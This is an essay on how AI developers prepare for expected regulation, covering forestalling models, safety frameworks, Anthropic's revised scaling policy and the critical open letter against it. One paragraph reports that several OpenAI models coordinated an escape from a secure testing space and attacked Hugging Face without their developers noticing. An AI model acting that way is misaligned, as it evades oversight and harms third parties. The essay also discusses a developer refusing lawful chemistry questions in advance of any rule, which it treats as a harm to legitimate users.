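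Developers choose a system's data and architecture before training, perhaps a year or more before release, when a rule may be only a proposal. They can leave the filters until the final weeks, when the rule's text may be public. Their forecasts of the rules are therefore least reliable when they make the most expensive choices. They can partly get around this by delaying whatever decisions they can, for example by selling access to a model for some months before deciding whether to publish its weights.

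### Who gains from an expected rule

Large companies can usually prepare more easily, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million compliance programme would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 25% at one that earns $20 million. In the managers' experiment, planned AI use fell more at firms with revenue under $10 million. Start-ups in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also had more trouble getting support for responsible-AI work, since many were struggling to survive.

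Thresholds partly offset this advantage. Under California's revenue test, a smaller rival can train an equally large model with fewer obligations. Its customers may still ask for the same documents, particularly banks or hospitals with their own regulators.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has no revenue test, and more companies will probably cross it as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26. A small developer that plans to remain exempt would have to fall further behind the frontier each year, unless the EU raises the threshold. Some experts have recommended raising it to 10^26. Crossing the current threshold is still expensive. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.4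 × 10^25 operations to train, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The effect of expected rules also depends on where a developer's customers are. Apple could sell phones elsewhere while it waited for clarity in Europe, but a start-up in Lyon with only European customers has no other market. The start-up may gain some months without its largest competitor, though.

Companies of any size can gain from a rule if they sell what it requires. DuPont hoped to do so when limits on CFCs opened a market for substitutes such as HFCs. In AI, these companies are auditors and makers of testing and monitoring software, and they depend on forecasts even more than developers do. An auditing firm that hired staff in July 2025 for California's planned compulsory audits lost that market within about two months, and Illinois didn't create a similar one until a year later.

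## Should developers hold systems to rules that may come? Arguments and replies

Auditors, testing firms and some developers stand to gain from an expected rule, but that doesn't determine whether developers should hold their systems to it. The first argument for doing so is that a model, and the products customers build on it, may still be in use after the rules in force at its release have changed. This matters less to a developer that replaces its model every few months than to one that publishes the weights or reuses the same training data in successive models.

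Law also lags behind what AI systems can do. Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February 2026, models could browse the web, run code and operate computers. Some dangers arise before any customer sees the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several OpenAI models coordinated an escape from a secure testing space and attacked Hugging Face, a research platform, without their developers noticing. A company that took only the precautions the law requires might not guard against such an event until legislators had studied it.

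But slow legislation is a reason to guard against dangers now, whether or not a rule is coming. A company that cannot foresee what models will do will also struggle to predict the rules about them. In 2023, Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined because it could not specify them for models several generations away.

A better argument for acting early is that regulators often don't know what a rule would cost. Companies know more, but they have reason to exaggerate. Thomas Lyon, an economist writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), argues that a company can settle the question by taking the step voluntarily, as DuPont did when it promised to stop making CFCs. Politicians may believe this more readily than they believe a lobbyist. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards it calls ASL-3, including software that blocks dangerous material about chemical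 and biological weapons. It has since said that the cost was reasonable. A legislator who wants to require something similar no longer has to rely on the industry's predictions, but might also conclude that companies are managing well enough without a law.

### Voluntary action that heads off a law

Forestalling means acting voluntarily so that lawmakers drop or soften a rule. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled it as a contest between companies and a public that must spend money and effort to get a law passed. The companies can avoid the law by giving the public enough of what it wants that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

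Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 3, for a net gain of 7. If the companies voluntarily adopt a safeguard worth 7.5, the law would add only 2.5, so nobody will spend 3 campaigning for it. The public ends up with 7.5 instead of 7, and the companies avoid both the stricter rule and the expense of fighting it. Everyone is slightly better off, even though the safeguard is weaker than the law would have been.

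Lyon concludes that industry-wide forestalling is unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can still use the resources they saved if the voluntary effort disappoints. That is persuasive as long as people can see what the companies are doing and a later campaign costs no more than an early one. But suppose the companies halve their effort to 3.75 after two years, and by then the industry has grown so influential that a campaign would cost 8. The law would add only 6.25, so again nobody campaigns. The public is left with about half of what it would have gained by insisting on a law at the start.

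Maxwell and his co-authors found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. The researchers measured that threat by the growth in membership of conservation groups, but rising membership could also mean that customers and employees had begun to care more about pollution. A fall in releases also doesn't show that the companies averted a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for voluntary cuts, including fear of lawsuits, fear of boycotts and the hope of fewer inspections, and an outsider could not tell from falling emissions which of these led to the cuts.

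The companies' purpose is clearer in the American chemical industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association required its members to join a safety programme called Responsible Care. Lyon lists preventing excessive government intervention among the programme's main aims, and quotes a past president of the association calling it the industry's "franchise to operate". Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The association had no real penalties for members that did little, so some may have mainly wanted the reputation.

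Defenders of voluntary action can reply that the threat of regulation may achieve some of what regulation would. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government sometimes does best to regulate with some probability rather than with certainty, because the threat alone encourages companies to develop cleaner technology. But companies lose this reason to continue once they believe that no law is coming.

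### Early choices that soften or tighten a standard

Even if a law is certain to pass, a company's early choices can affect how strict it is. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two companies, one selling a better product than the other, and a regulator about to set a minimum standard. In the model, if the better company can commit to a level of quality first, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society is worse off.

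This is surprising, since the company seems to be acting responsibly. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, helps explain it. A minimum standard normally pushes both companies to improve their products and cut their prices. A leader that has already fixed its quality won't respond to a stricter minimum, so the regulator presumably has less to gain by setting one. Lutz and his co-authors warn in particular about long delays between a law's passage and the detailed rules, which give companies time to fix their quality first.

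Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, found that the prospect of a stricter standard can both discourage and encourage innovation. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, companies decide how much to invest in meeting it cheaply, and the regulator may change the standard after seeing the results. Companies have a reason not to look for a cheap method, because finding one invites a stricter rule. But a company may look harder if the stricter rule would hurt its competitors more than it hurts the company.

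Puller calculated outcomes for one set of invented costs. The second column shows the share of pollution per unit of output that the final standard removes. The third shows the share of the greatest possible benefit to society that the rule achieves.

| Market and regulator | Pollution removed | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One company, standard fixed in advance | 90% | 98% |
| One company, standard can change | 77% | 83% |
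| Two companies, standard fixed in advance | 98% | 100% |
| Two companies, standard can change | 97% | 99% |

In Puller's model, a monopolist facing a flexible regulator invests nothing. With two companies, each knows that the other could invest and use the resulting rule against it, so both keep investing. But if four fifths or more of what one company learns leaks to the other, neither invests. The results also change if compliance costs one company much more than the other. At some cost differences, the leader invests heavily to get a rule that drives its rival out of the market. Puller cautions that the numbers depend on his assumptions, so they illustrate the two incentives but can't be used to predict how a particular industry will behave.

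Both incentives appear in real cases. Whirlpool developed efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, and an executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage". In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research on how to make cleaner petrol cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent. Unocal announced its claim in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, and courts later let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed.

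Drivers in California still got cleaner air. Lyon thinks such signals help society if regulators weigh the environment, prices and profits even-handedly, and may do harm if regulators favour a domestic company. In Unocal's case, a regulator would also have needed to ask who owned the method.

### How company frameworks became law

AI safety frameworks allow a rough test of these models. The research group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them included conditions for withholding a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

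California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, and New York and Illinois followed. Anthropic endorsed the Californian law and said it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improved or competition grew. The law does require developers to keep a framework, but it lets them decide most of the content and change it if they publish the new version and their reasons.

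So the frameworks did not prevent legislation, at least in these states. Legislators made a voluntary practice mandatory, which Anthropic says it had hoped for from the beginning. A milder objection, that the frameworks led to weaker laws, is harder to dismiss. California settled for a law much weaker than the vetoed SB 1047 and much closer to what companies were already doing. The frameworks may have made that compromise look sufficient. But the governor's veto and the industry's opposition could explain it equally well, and nobody can know what law California would have passed without the frameworks. Illinois did add compulsory audits, so the frameworks have not limited what the law requires everywhere.

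The result looks a little like the one in Lutz and his co-authors' model, with a leader moving first and a regulator setting a modest minimum. But the leader in that model commits permanently, whereas AI companies can rewrite their frameworks.

One objection is that the early movers steered the law against their competitors. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter that scientists, lawyers and technology executives published in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic did support a law, SB 53, that required little it wasn't already doing. But competitors can copy a published framework cheaply, and eleven companies wrote their own, so most of the discovery leaked, in Puller's terms. SB 53 also spares smaller companies its heaviest duties. The accusation would be stronger against a rule requiring safeguards that are expensive to develop.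 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory government vetting of the most advanced models before release. Such a rule would delay Anthropic's models too, and whether it favoured the company would depend on how much harder its rivals found the tests.

### Who chooses which future to prepare for?

A developer that prepares for one possible future rather than another affects people who had no say in the choice. If it trains a model to refuse certain chemistry questions because legislators may one day restrict them, a chemist with a lawful purpose loses that help today. The developer may also find the futures that suit its business the most plausible.

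The legal philosopher Lon Fuller helps explain what is wrong with this. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. To succeed, the king would have needed rules that were general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials who applied them as written. People can then know what the rules require before they act. The chemist in the example cannot read the rule behind the refusal, and no legislature has enacted it.

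Fuller was writing about governments, which can fine or imprison people. A company can't do either to the chemist, who may find another model. Few people would say a carmaker needs a public mandate to fit seat belts before the law requires them. The objection is therefore weak when early compliance adds a protection, such as better logs or faster incident reports. It is stronger when the developer blocks a lawful use, and stronger still if the few companies with the best models all block the same one.

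A developer can meet part of the objection by treating Fuller's list as advice. It can publish the rule it expects, how it interprets that rule and when it will review it, so that customers can object. It can also avoid promising what nobody can do. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Keeping the rules stable is harder. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy with effective dates between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may suit a technology that changes quickly, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

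However, publishing a forecast doesn't give anyone a vote on it. If a restriction would deprive many people of something they value and the danger is not urgent, the developer has good reason to wait for a legislature to decide.

### Why not test for the harm itself?

Developers can use forecasts to predict what lawmakers will probably do, but they need other grounds to judge whether a law would be right. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure that a government will make chatbots report users who criticise it. A developer with customers in that country has to plan for the law, but the forecast is no moral reason to build the reporting tool early. A good rule may also be unlikely to pass. Carbon dioxide from American power plants did the same damage whether or not Congress was about to tax it.

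It seems to follow that developers should ignore the forecasts and test for harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly criticizes Anthropic for focusing too much, since its first safety policy, on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current systems can do, including ordinary errors by chatbots. Anthropic says that its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks by design and that other policies deal with the rest. That answers the criticism of the policy's scope, but doesn't show how much effort the company puts into addressing each kind of harm.

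Testing for harm is also difficult. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A proposed law would not have made the danger clearer, but the company might have learned from it which evidence a regulator would want.

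Some duties have no separate harm to measure. No experiment can show that companies should report incidents within 72 hours rather than 80, but officials and companies both benefit from a shared deadline. Legislators may also have heard from people the developer never consulted, such as victims of fraud, and the developer can learn from a serious proposal about a harm it has missed.

A developer can therefore choose safeguards based on the harm they need to prevent, and use the forecast for matters like formats, deadlines and the order of work. If an expected rule would do harm, the developer can oppose it and has no moral reason to comply before being required to.

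### Moral standards that change with the technology

Another problem with moral forecasts is that a product can change the standards by which people judge it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this techno-moral change. The contraceptive pill, for example, made pregnancy much easier to avoid, and many people's views about sex outside marriage changed as its use spread. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have classified the ways this happens. A technology can give people new options or make old ones easier, alter their relationships with one another, and change what they notice.

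A company that sells AI companions might predict that by 2040 most people will think it normal to have a chatbot as their closest friend. If the prediction comes true, it will be partly because companies like this one sold so many companions. If the company treats that future approval as permission, it is using an effect of its own product to justify selling it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that today's opinion is final. Many people once objected to practices that now seem harmless, and some of what people now object to in AI companions may also seem harmless in 2040. Swierstra and his colleagues write scenarios in which a technology and people's morals change together. They use the scenarios to find likely disagreements, and do not claim that the later opinion is right.

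The company could judge its companion by both today's standards and those that may hold in 2040. If the companion persuades lonely users to stop seeing their friends, people in 2040 may well object as much as people do now, and the company should fix it. If users merely grow fond of it, the two standards may conflict, and the company then has to argue for one of them on its merits.

### The cost of acting alone

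A developer that delays a model to finish a safeguard bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose two developers each choose whether to delay. Each delay makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 3 to each developer. If both delay, each loses 2 from delaying. If only one delays, it loses 8 from delaying because the other takes its customers, and the other gains 5. The table shows each developer's net gain or loss.

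| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 4 | −5 |
| Developer releases | 8 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both release and get 0, although both would have got 4 if they had delayed. A law that imposed a penalty of more than 5 for releasing would change both decisions.

Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. According to PC Gamer, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said this had not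 happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible without help from other companies or governments. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

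The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards and adds nonbinding published safety goals and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. It makes no such promise for the situation in the table, where a careless competitor is close behind.

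Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a 2024 revision widened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They say the company nevertheless gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. They add that, because crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

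They first reacted negatively to the change and still have some objections. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that finds unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. Anthropic also still largely evaluates its own work. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would probably not have kept.

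Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. The damage extends beyond Anthropic because the forestalling model assumes that the public can judge what voluntary action is worth. A promise is worth less than it appears if the company that made it can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome.

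*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the letter. The letter says that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet "races to build it first". It also says that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

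Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is a poor description. The word fits an earlier revision somewhat better. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its stated reason, in a published list of changes, was that the main danger came from large numbers of users rather than from theft by a few employees. The letter's charge of racing is harder to answer, because Anthropic does not deny that it is developing the technology it warns about. It argues that others would build it anyway, with less care. Outsiders can't easily test that claim, and every company in a race could make it.

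The signatories would not agree on a remedy. They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI progress. Some, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run their own AI companies. The letter does not say whether Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause. In September, Anthropic replied to a departing researcher who had accused it of gambling with people's lives. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That could be true even if the industry's safeguards are inadequate.

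Anthropic thinks that a single company cannot slow down, and according to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The month before, Anthropic had proposed a worldwide suspension on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (The Star, 2026) notes that this condition is widely considered nearly impossible to meet soon. Such an offer can be sincere, but a company that is sure its competitors won't stop can also make it without expecting to have to stop itself.

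The competition argument is strongest when a measure would cause a long delay. Keeping better logs or rehearsing an incident report costs too little to make a company lose a market. If a law will soon bind every competitor, the company that moves first bears the extra cost alone only until the law takes effect. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without waiting for other companies. For the most expensive measures, its remaining promises to delay depend on who is ahead and how careful the others are, and Anthropic judges both itself.
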